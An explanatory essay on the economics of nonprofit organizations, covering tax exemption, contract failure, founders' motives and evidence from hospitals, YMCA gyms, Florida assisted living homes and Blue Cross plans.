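# Why nonprofits persist in some markets: tax exemption, government failure and ideological founders

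## The question and the terms it needs

A nonprofit is an organization that may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to owners or managers. American nonprofits accounted for 12.8 million jobs in 2022, or 9.9% of all private-sector jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonprofit Sector Research Data* (2024). They run most of the country's private hospitals, universities and museums, but hardly any of its factories, building firms or dental offices. Economists have long tried to explain this pattern, which now matters for artificial intelligence too. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, while its rival Anthropic is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose.

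In a chapter of Powell and Bromley's handbook *The Nonprofit Sector* (2020), the economist Maitreesh Ghatak asks how an organization that does not maximize profit can survive against competitors that do, particularly where those competitors can enter the market freely. For-profit firms have two advantages that seem enough to drive nonprofits out of every market. Their owners keep the gains from cutting waste or winning customers, which nobody at a nonprofit may do. The firms can also raise money by selling shares, which are claims on their future profits. A nonprofit has no such claims to sell, so it has to grow on gifts, grants, loans and saved surplus.

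In some industries it plainly can. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2024) worked out what part of private-sector jobs nonprofits held in each industry in 2017:

| Industry | Nonprofit share of private jobs, 2017 |
|---|---|
| Colleges and universities | 92% |
| Museums and historical sites | 87% |
| Hospitals | 84% |
| Elementary and secondary schools | 84% |
| Nursing and residential care | 35% |
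| Performing arts and spectator sports | 22% |
| Technical and trade schools | 14% |
| Dentists' offices | 1% |
| Construction, manufacturing, agriculture | under 1% |

Some closely related industries in this table differ in ways that any simple theory would struggle to explain. Hospitals and dentists both sell medical care to people who cannot easily judge it, yet nonprofits dominate hospital care and are almost absent from dentistry. Nonprofits are similarly far more common among universities than among trade schools, though both sell education.

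### Definitions

Economists call the rule against paying out the surplus the *nondistribution constraint*. Under this rule, a nonprofit can earn a surplus and pay salaries, but no one can claim what is left over as their own.

Most American nonprofits also have *tax exemption*, meaning freedom from income, property or sales tax that for-profit competitors pay. Donors can often deduct their gifts from their own taxable income, but this separate benefit helps the nonprofit only by making gifts larger. Governments expect exempt hospitals to benefit their communities in return, but some policymakers and researchers doubt that the hospitals do enough, according to KFF's *Key Facts About Hospitals* (2025).

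The legal scholar Henry Hansmann divided nonprofits by where their money comes from. A *donative* nonprofit, such as a famine-relief charity, gets most of its money from gifts. A *commercial* nonprofit gets most of its money from what its customers pay, as most nonprofit hospitals do. The distinction matters because generosity readily explains famine-relief charities but does not easily explain nonprofit hospitals that bill insurers for nearly everything they do.

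A *public good*, such as basic research or clean air, is one that many people can use at once and that is hard to withhold from those who do not pay. Firms that depend on sales supply too little of it because people can use it for free. Government often provides or funds public goods, and donors may do so where government does too little or nothing. Much of what nonprofits produce is not a public good. Only one patient at a time can use a hospital bed, for example, and the hospital can charge for it.

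*Nonprofit market share* is the part of an industry's output, capacity or customers that nonprofits hold, though researchers often use jobs or numbers of firms as stand-ins. The choice of measure can change the share a great deal. The American Hospital Association's *Fast Facts on U.S. Hospitals, 2026* (2026) counted 5,121 community hospitals, the ordinary kind open to the public, in fiscal 2024. Nonprofits ran 58% of them, for-profit companies 24%, and state and local governments 18%. Without the government hospitals, the nonprofit share rises to 71%. Measured by workers instead of hospitals, it is the 84% in the table, mostly because nonprofit hospitals are bigger. In 2017 the average nonprofit hospital site had 814 employees, and the average for-profit site had 167. Hospital care also consists of several markets. By KFF's figures, for-profit companies own 84% of rehabilitation hospitals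 and 82% of long-term acute care hospitals.

### Contract failure, the view to beat

The best-known answer to the puzzle is *contract failure*, which Hansmann set out in 1980. When buyers cannot judge quality, a seller can skimp without losing sales, and an owner who keeps the savings has a strong incentive to do so. A nonprofit manager has less incentive because they cannot take the savings as profit. Buyers know this, so they prefer the nonprofit and may pay it more. Donors who cannot see whether their money reaches the needy prefer nonprofits for the same reason. The protection is partial, because managers can still spend a surplus on high salaries and pleasant offices, and they also have less incentive to cut real waste. Ghatak, in Powell and Bromley, adds that hard-to-judge quality is neither necessary nor sufficient for nonprofits to appear. For example, quality is also hard to judge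 in law and accounting, where the usual form is a profit-sharing partnership.

### The founder's choice

*Theories of Firm Behavior in the Nonprofit Sector* (Malani, Philipson and David, 2003) puts contract failure and its rival theories in one framework so that they can be compared. The framework is built around a founder who must choose a legal form before opening for business. The founder may care about money, and may also care about the quantity and quality of the firm's output.

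A founder can keep a for-profit firm's profit as income, but can draw on a nonprofit's surplus only through perks such as a company car. A dollar of perks is worth at most a dollar of cash, since the founder could have bought the same car with the cash. The law may also restrict a nonprofit to certain activities, such as charitable or educational work. But a nonprofit pays lower taxes, may attract donations, and may be able to charge higher prices. The founder works out the best result available under each form and chooses the better one.

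Their condition compares two levels of satisfaction. A simpler version treats everything as a sum of money and adds a term for share capital, which their model leaves out. The founder chooses the nonprofit form when

$$T + D + P + M > L + K$$

where

- $T$ is the tax the firm saves by being exempt;
- $D$ is the donations it would not get as a for-profit;
- $P$ is any extra that customers pay because they trust a nonprofit;
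- $M$ is the value the founder personally places on the mission the surplus will serve;
- $L$ is the loss from not being able to take the profit out as cash;
- $K$ is the cost of doing without share capital.

Each explanation emphasizes a different term. For tax exemption, that term is $T$. The economist Burton Weisbrod argued that people who want more of a public good than government provides will pay for more of it themselves, and their money is included in $D$. Others point to ideological entrepreneurs, who start schools or clinics to advance a belief and for whom $M$ is the large term. Contract failure works through $P$, and also through $D$ when donors need the reassurance.

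The right-hand side also varies. $L$ is small in a business that would not make much profit anyway. $K$ is small for a counseling service that needs two rooms and a telephone, but it can be very large for a firm that must buy costly equipment years before its customers pay.

A hypothetical clinic earns $1 million a year before property and sales taxes. As a for-profit, it owes $300,000 in these taxes however it spends the rest, so a founder who wants only money takes home $700,000. As a nonprofit, it keeps the full $1 million, but the founder can take that money only as perks. If the founder values each dollar of perks at 40 cents, the $1 million is worth $400,000 to them, so they would choose the for-profit despite the tax exemption.

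Suppose the founder values each dollar spent on treating poor patients at 80 cents. The nonprofit's $1 million is then worth $800,000 to the founder, who chooses it over $700,000 in cash from a for-profit clinic. Without the exemption, the nonprofit would also have only $700,000. Spending that on patients would be worth $560,000 to the founder, who would choose the for-profit form instead. This nonprofit therefore depends on both the tax break and the founder's sense of mission, and a researcher could correctly credit either one.

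$M$ is the hardest of the six terms to define. Malani and colleagues recount that Milton Friedman asked in 1970 why someone who wants to help the needy would not run an ordinary company, buy what the needy lack from the cheapest supplier, and hand it out. On that view, love of the mission explains why someone would give money away, but not why they would accept the nondistribution constraint. Malani and colleagues offer several replies. Founders may want the satisfaction of doing the work themselves. Finding the needy takes effort, and an organization already serving them may do it at lower cost. And where quality is hard to judge, buying from the cheapest supplier may get the needy something shoddy. This last reply relies on the premise of contract failure, so the two explanations partly overlap.

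### Why the explanations are hard to tell apart

Because the terms are added together, evidence for one explanation is seldom evidence against another. A finding that nonprofits do better where taxes are high supports $T$ but is evidence neither for nor against the other terms. A case in which two explanations lead to different predictions would help, but such cases are rarer than one might expect.

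Malani and colleagues compared the predictions of three theories of the nonprofit firm. The first is that founders care about output or quality for its own sake, which they call altruism. The second is that buyers cannot judge quality, and the third is that nonprofit hospitals are really cooperatives that doctors run for their own income. For each theory, they worked out how a market with both nonprofit and for-profit firms would respond to various changes, and the predictions were mostly the same. For example, higher taxes on for-profit firms should raise the nonprofit share whether founders are altruists or buyers simply trust nonprofits more.

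They found an even closer match in a footnote to the market model of Darius Lakdawalla and Tomas Philipson, in which altruistic founders rely on donations. If the founders instead want only money, choose the nonprofit form for its tax breaks and take the surplus as perks, the market can behave in the same way, and an outsider could not tell the two kinds of founder apart from prices and market shares. The nonprofits would then be the higher-cost firms, whereas in the original model the for-profits are.

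Donations offer one way to distinguish altruism from contract failure. If donations stopped, altruistic founders in these models could not fund their extra output, and nonprofits would disappear. Under contract failure, nonprofits could survive because buyers would still want a seller they could trust. Hospitals come close to a natural test, since nonprofits dominate even though donations are a tiny fraction of their revenue. This is evidence against donations as the main support of nonprofit hospitals, but it does not show that trust supports them, because they are also tax-exempt.

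Prices offer another test of contract failure. If buyers value the assurance of a nonprofit, they should pay more for nonprofit care than for for-profit care of the same observable quality. Malani and colleagues knew of only one study that had checked this, Philipson's work on American nursing homes. It estimated the nonprofit premium at about 5% in 1985 and zero in 1995, and neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero. This is evidence against contract failure but far from refutes it, because the method assumes perfect competition, while many states required a permit to open a nursing home, and the only measure of quality was whether a home had certification.

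When forced to choose, the three economists preferred altruism, "but only barely". Their evidence came entirely from health care, mostly from the 1980s and 1990s. They did not test Weisbrod's theory.

### Founding, survival and share

Much confusion comes from treating three questions as one: why people start nonprofits, why existing ones last, and what share of a market nonprofits hold.

The inequality above describes only a founder's decision to start a nonprofit. Surviving is easier than starting, because an existing nonprofit must cover its costs but owes no shareholder a return on its buildings, and nobody can sell it and keep the money. When demand falls, a for-profit owner may close and put the capital to better use elsewhere, while a nonprofit's buildings, equipment and funds tend to stay where they are. Economists call this *trapped capital*. A nonprofit hospital can therefore go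 on treating patients for decades in a town where no one would choose to found it today. The inequality has no term for trapped capital, which can explain why old nonprofits persist but not why anyone started them.

Share differs because it also depends on what competitors do. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *nonprofit organizations state and regional employment trends* (2025) reports that nonprofits held 41.6% of private jobs in health care and social assistance in 2022, down from 43% in 2017, even though they added about 154,000 jobs over those five years. In private education, the nonprofit share fell from 71% to 69.8% over the same period while nonprofits added about 89,000 jobs. The nonprofit share fell in both sectors because for-profit firms grew faster.

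Nonprofits can also gain share without doing anything to earn it. Between 2007 and 2010, during a deep recession, nonprofit employment grew by 5.5% while for-profit employment fell by 8.1%, so the nonprofit share of all private jobs rose from 9.2% to 10.5%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the difference to the industries nonprofits work in, chiefly health care and education. The share could have risen even if patients and students trusted nonprofits no more than before. The nonprofit share of the whole economy is therefore poor evidence about any of the explanations, and studies of a single industry are more useful.

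Geography raises the same difficulty. In 2022 nonprofits held 15.5% of private jobs in the Northeast and 7.6% in the South. The Bureau of Labor Statistics cites Johns Hopkins University researchers who trace part of the regional pattern to history. In their account, the Northeast built up private nonprofit colleges and hospitals in the colonial era, while the Midwest and West later relied more on public universities and, after the Second World War, on for-profit health care. If they are right, some of today's gap comes from decisions founders made before the United States had an income tax. Present-day tax rates cannot have caused those decisions, but they may have had a large effect on how big the surviving institutions have grown and how many for-profit rivals they face.

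## Hospitals and schools in high-tax and low-tax US states

If tax exemption keeps nonprofits in business, they should hold a larger share of the market where taxes are higher. Economists have been able to test this because American states and cities set many of their own tax rates. Most who studied corporate income tax found the expected pattern. The results for property tax conflict, and the research does not establish that exemption from either tax causes nonprofits to hold a larger share.

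### From a tax bill to a market share

Private nonprofit colleges generally pay no property tax or federal or state corporate income tax, and often no sales tax, as Hansmann explains in *Why Are Colleges and Universities Exempt from Taxes?* (2013). Their lenders often owe no income tax on the interest, so the colleges can borrow more cheaply. Nonprofit hospitals get much the same treatment.

Most states grant the property tax exemption only for property that a nonprofit both owns and uses for a charitable purpose. Sjoquist and Stoycheva's research review, *The Property Tax Exemption for Nonprofits* (2008), cites a 2002 survey in which only seventeen states exempted space that a nonprofit rents from a for-profit landlord. A nonprofit that rents therefore gains little from the exemption in most of the country.

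Suppose a hospital has $100 million of assets and a surplus of $6 million before tax. As a for-profit, it would owe $0.6 million in property tax, which it could deduct from its taxable income. It would then owe 21% federal income tax on the remaining $5.4 million, or $1.134 million. Exemption from both taxes would save it $1.734 million a year. If the hospital had no surplus, exemption would save it only the $0.6 million.

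For any firm whose surplus is larger than its property tax bill, the saving is

$$pV + t(S - pV) = tS + (1 - t)\,pV$$

where $V$ is the value of its taxable property, $p$ the property tax rate, $S$ the surplus before either tax, and $t$ the income tax rate. Because property tax is deductible, each extra dollar of it adds only 79 cents to a profitable hospital's saving. The saving is the term $T$ in the founder's choice between legal forms. It is largest for a profitable organization that owns expensive buildings in a high-tax city, and close to nothing for one that breaks even in rented rooms.

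A nonprofit can use the money it saves through tax exemption to charge less than a for-profit rival with the same costs. As customers move to the nonprofit, the least profitable for-profit firms close or never open, and nonprofits' share of the market rises. But the saving may never reach customers. According to Sjoquist and Stoycheva, the economist Richard Steinberg pointed out in 1991 that a nonprofit could also spend it on services with wider public benefits, or let its costs rise through inattentive management and generous staff benefits. A hospital that wastes the whole saving attracts no customers with it, though the exemption may still keep the hospital open.

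### What the exemption was worth to hospitals

Gentry and Penrod (1998), in *The Tax Benefits of Not-for-Profit Hospitals*, estimated what American nonprofit hospitals would have owed in 1995 if they had lost their exemptions and changed nothing else. For income tax, they applied the 35% federal rate of the time, plus state rates, to the net income of 2,801 hospitals. The total was $4.6 billion, of which $4.1 billion was federal. For property tax, they assumed a rate of 1.6% of fixed assets such as buildings and equipment, the average that for-profit hospitals had paid in 1992. That came to another $1.7 billion.

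The income tax method seems sound. When Gentry and Penrod applied it to 622 for-profit hospitals, they estimated $946 million in income taxes, close to the $976 million reported by eight listed companies that owned 562 hospitals. The property tax figure is rougher because nonprofit hospitals may be in places with higher or lower rates than for-profit hospitals pay.

Without the exemption, the median nonprofit hospital would have paid 1.9% of patient revenue in income tax and 0.7% of total revenue in property tax. The median for-profit hospital's income tax was 2.5% of patient revenue. Nonprofits had less to gain from the exemption because they were less profitable. Their median return on fixed assets from treating patients was zero, compared with 10.4% at for-profit hospitals. About 30% of the income tax saving came from not being taxed on investment income, and most of that went to hospitals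 with large endowments.

*Now You're Tax-Exempt, Now You're Not*, by Larson and Carroll, cites an estimate published in 2015 by Rosenbaum and colleagues that nonprofit hospitals' tax exemptions were worth more than $24.6 billion. That is nearly four times the 1995 total of $6.3 billion. Part of the increase comes from higher prices and a larger hospital industry, so each hospital's advantage over its rivals has not necessarily quadrupled.

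Rudnick (1993) believes, in *State and Local Taxes on Nonprofit Organizations*, that property tax probably matters more than income tax to most nonprofits. Hospitals are different because many earn a surplus, and the federal tax on it would be heavy.

The federal tax rate is the same in every state, so state and local taxes are the only taxes that can explain why nonprofits hold more of the market in one state than in another. Exemption from them made up about 35% of the total tax saving in Gentry and Penrod's figures. If the federal exemption sustains nonprofit hospitals equally in every state, a comparison between states won't show it.

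The tax differences between states are also small relative to a hospital's budget. Gentry and Penrod used local property tax rates in three states to calculate what each nonprofit hospital would have owed without the exemption. The median bill was 0.6% of revenue in New Jersey and 1.4% in Wisconsin. By comparison, for-profit hospitals' operating margins were 7.9 percentage points higher than those of nonprofits with similar characteristics. Even if the tax explanation is right, a gap of less than 1% of revenue is unlikely to transform a market.

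### Making up for the lack of shareholders

Hansmann's 1981 paper, *The Rationale for Exempting Nonprofit Organizations from Corporate Income Taxation*, justified the exemption on the grounds that nonprofits find it hard to grow without selling shares. Gifts are unreliable, and commercial nonprofits get few of them. Lenders want security, much of which comes from buildings and equipment that the nonprofit has already paid for. A dollar of surplus therefore pays for new capacity and also makes lenders willing to lend more. At 1981 rates, an income tax would have taken about half of that dollar. In the founder's choice, $T$ helps offset $K$, the cost of doing without share capital.

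Hansmann did not think that difficulty raising capital was enough to justify a tax break. If nonprofits differed from for-profit firms only in this way, subsidizing them would be wasteful, and the industry would be better left to the for-profits. He thought the exemption made sense only where nonprofits serve customers better, and the main reason they might do so is contract failure. Yet he considered contract failure a weak explanation for nonprofit hospitals, and he thought many of them already had too much capital. His argument is therefore weakest for nonprofit hospitals, which save billions of dollars through the exemption.

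The exemption from income tax also helps some nonprofits far more than others. A nonprofit that spends all its revenue on wages, supplies and replacing worn-out equipment has no taxable income, so it would owe no income tax even without an exemption. A growing nonprofit would owe some, because a firm must usually spread the deduction for a new building over many years. Without exemptions, both would owe property and sales taxes.

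Hansmann observed that the income tax exemption would therefore lose value if firms could deduct the full cost of an investment immediately. Suppose the hospital in the earlier example spends the $5.4 million it has left after property tax on a new wing. If it could deduct the full cost that year, its taxable income would be zero. Exemption would then save it only the $0.6 million in property tax, not $1.734 million. Exemption would still reduce income tax for nonprofits that must save for several years before building, because without it the cash they set aside would be taxable in the meantime.

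In Hansmann's model, a corporate income tax raises the price a for-profit hospital must charge to give its investors a normal return. A nonprofit has no investors to pay, so it benefits from the higher price. It would benefit even if the state taxed nonprofits too, because a nonprofit that is not growing would owe nothing. A larger nonprofit share in states with high corporate taxes could therefore be due mainly to the tax on for-profits and only partly to the exemption.

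### Tax rates and nonprofit share

Hansmann tested the tax explanation himself in 1987, using data from all fifty states on hospitals, nursing homes, vocational schools, and primary and secondary schools. *Do Higher Property Tax Rates Increase the Market Share of Nonprofit Hospitals?* (Chang and Tuckman, 1990) compared counties within Tennessee. *The Effect of Tax Exemption on the Market Share of Nonprofit Hospitals* (Gulley and Santerre, 1993) followed the states over twenty years. Sjoquist and Stoycheva also describe two studies of corporate income tax alone, by Mullner and Hadley in 1984 and by Hu in 2006.

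In the table, "significant" means that chance alone would be unlikely to produce a result so strong.

| Study | Places and years | Measure of market share | Where property tax is higher | Where corporate income tax is higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hansmann (1987) | 50 states, 1975 | Beds in hospitals and nursing homes; enrollment in vocational schools; number of primary and secondary schools, leaving out religious ones | Nonprofit share larger in all four markets, but significant only for vocational schools | Nonprofit share larger, generally significant |
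| Chang and Tuckman | Tennessee counties, 1982–85 | Days that patients spent in hospital | Nonprofit share smaller, significant | Not compared |
| Gulley and Santerre | 50 states and Washington, D.C., every five years, 1967–87 | Hospital beds | Nonprofit share larger, significant | Nonprofit share larger, significant |
| Mullner and Hadley (1984) | States, 1972–83 | Change in for-profit share of hospitals | Not compared | No significant effect on for-profit share |
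| Hu (2006) | 50 states and Washington, D.C., 1975–2000 | Hospital beds; admissions | Not compared | Nonprofit share larger |

The evidence on property tax is weak. Hansmann's one significant result was for vocational schools, where nonprofits are scarce. When he used data for the largest city in each state, he found no significant link in any of the four markets. Yet he had argued that the exemption should be especially attractive in city centers, where property tax rates are usually high.

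Chang and Tuckman's result is the opposite of what the tax explanation predicts. Comparing hospitals within one state has the advantage that they all face the same state laws and state income tax. Counties with higher property tax were more likely to have only one hospital, but that hospital was no more likely to be a nonprofit. However, many Tennessee counties had one hospital or none, so nonprofits and for-profits often did not compete within the same county, which makes the study a poor test of what happens when they do.

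Gulley and Santerre found a small positive link between the property tax rate and nonprofit share. The elasticity was 0.041, meaning that a 10% higher rate was associated with a nonprofit share about 0.4% larger. In a state where nonprofits held 60% of hospital beds, a 10% rise in the rate would bring their share to about 60.2%, and doubling the rate would add about two percentage points.

It is also unclear which hospitals lost market share to nonprofits. Gulley and Santerre estimated separate equations for nonprofit, for-profit and government hospitals, and found that the for-profit share was not significantly lower where property tax was higher. Larson and Carroll report that public hospitals had a smaller share there. But public hospitals do not normally pay property tax either, so the exemption gives nonprofits no advantage over them. It is therefore doubtful that the exemption explains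 even the small effect Gulley and Santerre found.

The results for corporate income tax are more consistent. Three of the four studies that examined it found a larger nonprofit share where the rate was higher, and Gulley and Santerre also found a significantly smaller for-profit share. The contrast is puzzling because both taxes fall on capital, and Sjoquist and Stoycheva argue that they should have similar effects.

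Poor measurement may be part of the reason. A state has one schedule of corporate tax rates, but property tax rates differ from town to town. Gentry and Penrod found that a quarter of Wisconsin's nonprofit hospitals were in places with property tax rates below 2.4% and another quarter were in places with rates above 3.2%. A statewide average is therefore a poor estimate of the rate a particular hospital would pay, and this kind of error tends to make a real effect harder to detect.

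### Other differences between the states

High-tax and low-tax states differ in many ways besides taxes, so comparing their hospitals does not isolate the effect of taxes. In 1995, Gentry and Penrod found no for-profit general hospitals in Connecticut, Maine, New Jersey, Rhode Island or Vermont, while Texas, Florida and California had nearly half of all for-profit hospital beds. Part of this pattern may date from the colonial era. Fast population growth can also favor for-profit firms because they can raise money quickly.

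Following the same states over time can remove the effect of differences that never change, such as a state's colonial history. Mullner and Hadley found no significant relationship between changes in tax rates and changes in market share. This is weak evidence against the tax explanation, because hospital buildings last for decades and eleven years may be too short for a change in tax rates to alter who owns them.

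Nonprofits could also be one cause of high property tax rates. When they own a large part of a town, less property is left to tax, and the town may raise the rate on the rest. Calabrese and Carroll, cited by Larson and Carroll, found that homeowners paid somewhat more property tax in counties where nonprofits held more property. If nonprofits do raise tax rates, the already weak link between property tax and nonprofit share would overstate the effect of the exemption.

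Market share also doesn't show which organizations entered a market, left it or stayed out. If a state has ten nonprofit and ten for-profit hospitals of equal size, and five for-profits close after a tax increase, the nonprofit share rises from 50% to 67%. The share would rise by the same amount if no hospital closed and ten new nonprofits of that size opened. In the first case, the tax has only driven out for-profits and left patients with fewer hospitals, while in the second, the exemption may have encouraged people to found nonprofits.

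According to Larson and Carroll, a 2008 study by Harrison found that new nonprofits tended to locate in higher-tax states, and that those which earned more from their services were more sensitive to property tax. But the founders may have already decided to open a nonprofit and then chosen a state where the exemption was worth more, so the finding does not show that taxes affected their choice of legal form. Sjoquist and Stoycheva found no research that separated the choice of location from the choice of legal form, and they called for studies of how the size of the exemption affects entry and exit.

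Income and property taxes make buildings and equipment more expensive, so an exempt hospital should use more of them relative to staff than a taxed one. But after allowing for size, teaching and other characteristics, Gentry and Penrod found that nonprofit hospitals had more employees per bed than for-profits and spent a smaller share of their costs on capital. Difficulty in raising money may have canceled out the effect of the exemption, as Hansmann's argument would suggest, or the exemption may have had little effect on how hospitals operated.

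The exemption explains even less convincingly why nonprofits appear in some industries and not others, because in several industries it came after the nonprofits did. Hansmann recounted in 1981 that the Internal Revenue Service had once exempted hospitals as charities only if they gave a meaningful amount of free or cheap care to the poor. By the 1960s the typical nonprofit hospital no longer did so, and in 1969 the agency dropped the requirement instead of taxing most of the industry. It similarly broadened the definition of an educational institution to include theaters and orchestras. In a rare exception, it refused to exempt automobile clubs, but many of them remained nonprofits anyway.

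In 1965 Congress denied federal financial aid to students at for-profit colleges, and in 1972 it lifted the blanket ban. By Hansmann's account, the for-profit sector was 30 times larger in 2009 than in 1974 and enrolled a third of all students at private institutions. Nearly all the for-profit colleges depended heavily on federal student aid. Nonprofit colleges kept their tax exemption throughout, but it was not enough to protect their market share once their rivals had a large subsidy too.

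## When the tax exemption was withdrawn or lost value

Comparisons between states do not show whether taxes or some other difference explains where nonprofits are common. A better test would change only the exemption. Florida came close in 2006, when its legislators removed one property tax exemption by mistake. Congress had already ended the full federal exemption for a large group of health insurers in 1986. In 2017 it made nonprofit hospitals' exemption less valuable by cutting the tax that their for-profit rivals pay. Most of the established nonprofits in these cases seem to have carried on. It is harder to know whether people would found as many new ones without the exemption. The most detailed evidence on that question is a simulation of the market for gyms.

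### Fitness centers

Many American towns have both commercial gyms and a YMCA, a nonprofit that usually runs a fitness center and often children's programs. Harrison and Seim (2018), in *Nonprofit tax exemptions, for-profit competition, and spillovers to community services*, estimated how many towns would have a YMCA if YMCAs had to pay property tax. They had no repeal to study, so they modeled how gyms decide whether to enter a market.

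Their data covered 629 local markets with between 10,000 and 200,000 people, each far enough from other sizable towns that most residents would use a gym nearby. These markets had 2,117 for-profit gyms in total, and 266 of the markets (42%) had a YMCA fitness center.

In a simplified form of the model, the payoffs to a for-profit gym and to a YMCA are

$$\Pi_F = (1-t)(B_F - C_F - \eta T), \qquad \Pi_Y = B_Y - C_Y$$

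where

- $B$ is the benefit of operating before fixed costs, which depends on the town's population, income and number of rival gyms;
- $C$ is fixed costs other than tax;
- $T$ is the property tax bill, which a YMCA does not pay;
- $\eta$ is how strongly that bill reduces the payoff;
- $t$ is the income tax rate.

For a YMCA, $B$ also includes any value it places on serving more people. The data cannot separate this from ordinary revenue.

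A gym enters if its payoff is at least zero. For-profit gyms therefore keep entering until one more would lose money. Income tax takes a share of any profit but cannot turn a profit into a loss, so in this version of the model property tax is the only tax that can keep a gym out.

Harrison and Seim looked for the values that best reproduced the gyms present in each market. They estimated $\eta$ from the fact that for-profit gyms were scarcer where property tax was higher, even after allowing for differences in population, income and health. They then simulated a repeal of the exemption by subtracting $\eta T$ from each YMCA's payoff. In effect, each YMCA had the same tax bill as a typical for-profit gym in its town, which averaged about $6,600 a year.

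The model predicted that about 26% fewer markets would have a YMCA. It also predicted that few for-profit gyms would replace them, with the average number of fitness centers, counting both kinds, falling from 3.19 to 3.12 per market. The two seem to serve different customers. YMCAs were more common where more people lived alone and fewer had college degrees, while the number of for-profit gyms depended more on the size of the town. Even if every YMCA disappeared, the model predicted only 3% more for-profit gyms. In this industry, the exemption seems to help nonprofits open without taking much business from for-profits.

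In a second version of the model, a YMCA could choose between running a fitness center alone and running one with youth programs. Harrison and Seim estimated that the number of centers with youth programs would fall by about 20% without the tax exemption. Their more detailed figures imply a fall closer to 15%, since they predicted the loss of 32 of about 220 after-school programs. The property tax that the remaining YMCAs paid would cover less than 5% of the cost of an average after-school program.

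All of these figures are predictions. No YMCA in the data lost its exemption, so Harrison and Seim had to assume that YMCAs would respond to tax as for-profit gyms do. But 80% of the for-profits had fewer than ten employees, while the most common size for a YMCA was 50 to 99, so a $6,600 tax bill would probably matter less to a YMCA. When Harrison and Seim instead assumed that the tax would take the same proportion of each type's payoff, they predicted that the number of YMCAs would fall by only 10%. However, YMCA buildings seem to be worth more than commercial gyms, so their real tax bills would be higher.

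The data show which centers existed, not when or why someone founded them. The median YMCA had been listed in business directories since 1984 or earlier, compared with 2003 for the median for-profit gym, but the model of entry treats every center as if it had just decided whether to open under current conditions. The 26% is therefore the predicted drop in the number of towns with a YMCA if each YMCA had to be founded again and pay the tax, not a prediction that a quarter of existing YMCAs would close.

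### Florida's assisted living homes

Assisted living homes provide housing, meals and personal care to adults who need some help. In 2006 Florida moved its rules for these homes out of the chapter of state law that covers nursing homes. Nonprofit homes had qualified for their property tax exemption as a type of nursing home, so the move accidentally made them ineligible. The legislature corrected the mistake in 2017. The loss is a useful test of the exemption's effect because legislators were not responding to anything the nonprofit homes had done.

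Larson and Carroll studied ten financial measures from the federal tax returns of the homes' nonprofit owners, including revenue, donations, salaries and debts. They tested whether each measure changed with the share of the owner's property value that the exemption covered. Nine showed no significant relationship. The tenth, total expenses, was significant only at the 10% level, and chance alone would produce an average of one such result in ten tests. The paper also reports the direction of this relationship inconsistently, linking lower expenses to having the exemption in the main text but to losing it in the abstract.

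Larson and Carroll concluded that the loss had essentially no effect on the homes' operations. But they could easily have missed a moderate effect. The typical owner spent about $5.5 million a year, and the largest spent more than $1 billion. A 1.5% tax on $5 million of property would be $75,000, or about 1.4% of the typical owner's spending, which is hard to detect among ordinary budget changes. Some owners also had other property tax exemptions, which on average covered about as much of their property's value as the one they lost. Larson and Carroll also had only one return from 2018, so they had almost no evidence about what happened after the exemption came back.

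The study is even less informative about survival. Larson and Carroll found the homes through state records that covered only the previous five years. Any home that had closed in 2008 because it could not pay the tax would not have been in their sample.

The study did not count how many nonprofit homes opened or closed, or compare nonprofits' market share before and after the change. At the time of the study, nonprofits ran 194 of Florida's 3,082 homes, or 6%, and had about 11% of the beds because their homes were larger. Without similar figures from before 2006, these cannot show whether losing the exemption reduced either share. The average nonprofit owner had acquired its home in 2003, compared with 2009 for the average for-profit owner, so many nonprofits had kept their homes through the entire period without the exemption.

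### Blue Cross and Blue Shield

Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans are health insurers that share a national brand. *An Economic Analysis of Health Plan Conversions* (Beaulieu, 2004) reports that hospitals started most Blue Cross plans in the 1920s and 1930s. Governments exempted the plans from tax and expected them to insure people other companies would not.

Commercial insurers entered the market in the 1940s, and the plans gradually adopted many of their methods. By the 1980s, both groups based large employers' premiums on their workers' past claims. *Comparing Blue Cross and Blue Shield Plans With Commercial Insurers* (1986), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, examined how different they still were. GAO asked five commercial insurers whether they would have accepted 129 high-risk people whom the plans had insured. Of these people, 67% would have been accepted by at least one insurer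 and the rest by none. The plans warned that without the exemption they could not afford to keep subsidizing high-risk customers.

Congress ended the full exemption later that year but left the plans some advantages. Section 833 of the tax code, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Treatment of Blue Cross and Blue Shield organizations, etc*, taxes the plans like insurers that have shareholders but allows them a special deduction. An IRS memorandum concluded that one plan lost these benefits when it converted to a for-profit company and issued stock, so federal tax law still gave plans a reason not to convert.

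The national association required its member plans to be nonprofits until June 1994, Relias Media reported, so a plan that converted before then would have had to give up the brand. The plans' behavior between 1986 and 1994 is therefore poor evidence of how much the exemption had mattered to them.

Once the association changed its rule, conversions began. Beaulieu counted 14 by 2003, about a fifth of the 63 plans that had existed in 1996. Through mergers, the number of plans fell to 41 over the same seven years. Most places still have a nonprofit plan today. NAIC's *Premium Tax and Other Assessments (Non-Profit Health Plans/BCBS Plans)* (2025), a chart by the association of state insurance regulators, gives the plans' legal status in December 2025:

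| Legal status of the state's plan | States, including Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|
| Nonprofit, including nonprofit mutuals | 30 |
| Other mutual companies, which belong to their policyholders | 9 |
| For-profit, not a mutual | 4 |
| One nonprofit and one for-profit (California) | 1 |
| Not stated | 7 |

These figures count places, not companies or customers, and some companies operate in several states. The count of for-profits is probably too low, because the seven states with no entry include Georgia, where regulators approved a conversion in the 1990s, and Missouri, where the for-profit company WellPoint ran the plan by 2004. But even if all seven have only for-profit plans, nonprofits survive in 31 of the 51 places almost forty years after Congress ended the full exemption.

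Losing the exemption may have made the nonprofit form less attractive, but it was probably not the main reason for the conversions, because converting usually meant paying more tax. In 2002, for example, CareFirst, which ran the plans in Maryland, Delaware and Washington, D.C., applied to become a for-profit so that WellPoint could buy it for $1.3 billion. Its managers cited an estimated $20 million a year in extra tax receipts as one of the public benefits.

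State taxes on insurance premiums do not explain the pattern either. The NAIC's chart shows that Alabama, Florida, South Dakota, Tennessee and Wyoming tax their plans at the same rate as other insurers, yet all five plans are nonprofits. The plans listed in Maine and New York are for-profits, even though those states exempt nonprofit plans from the tax. *Show Californians the money*, a healthinsurance.org article, recounts how California revoked Blue Shield of California's state tax exemption. The plan is still a nonprofit.

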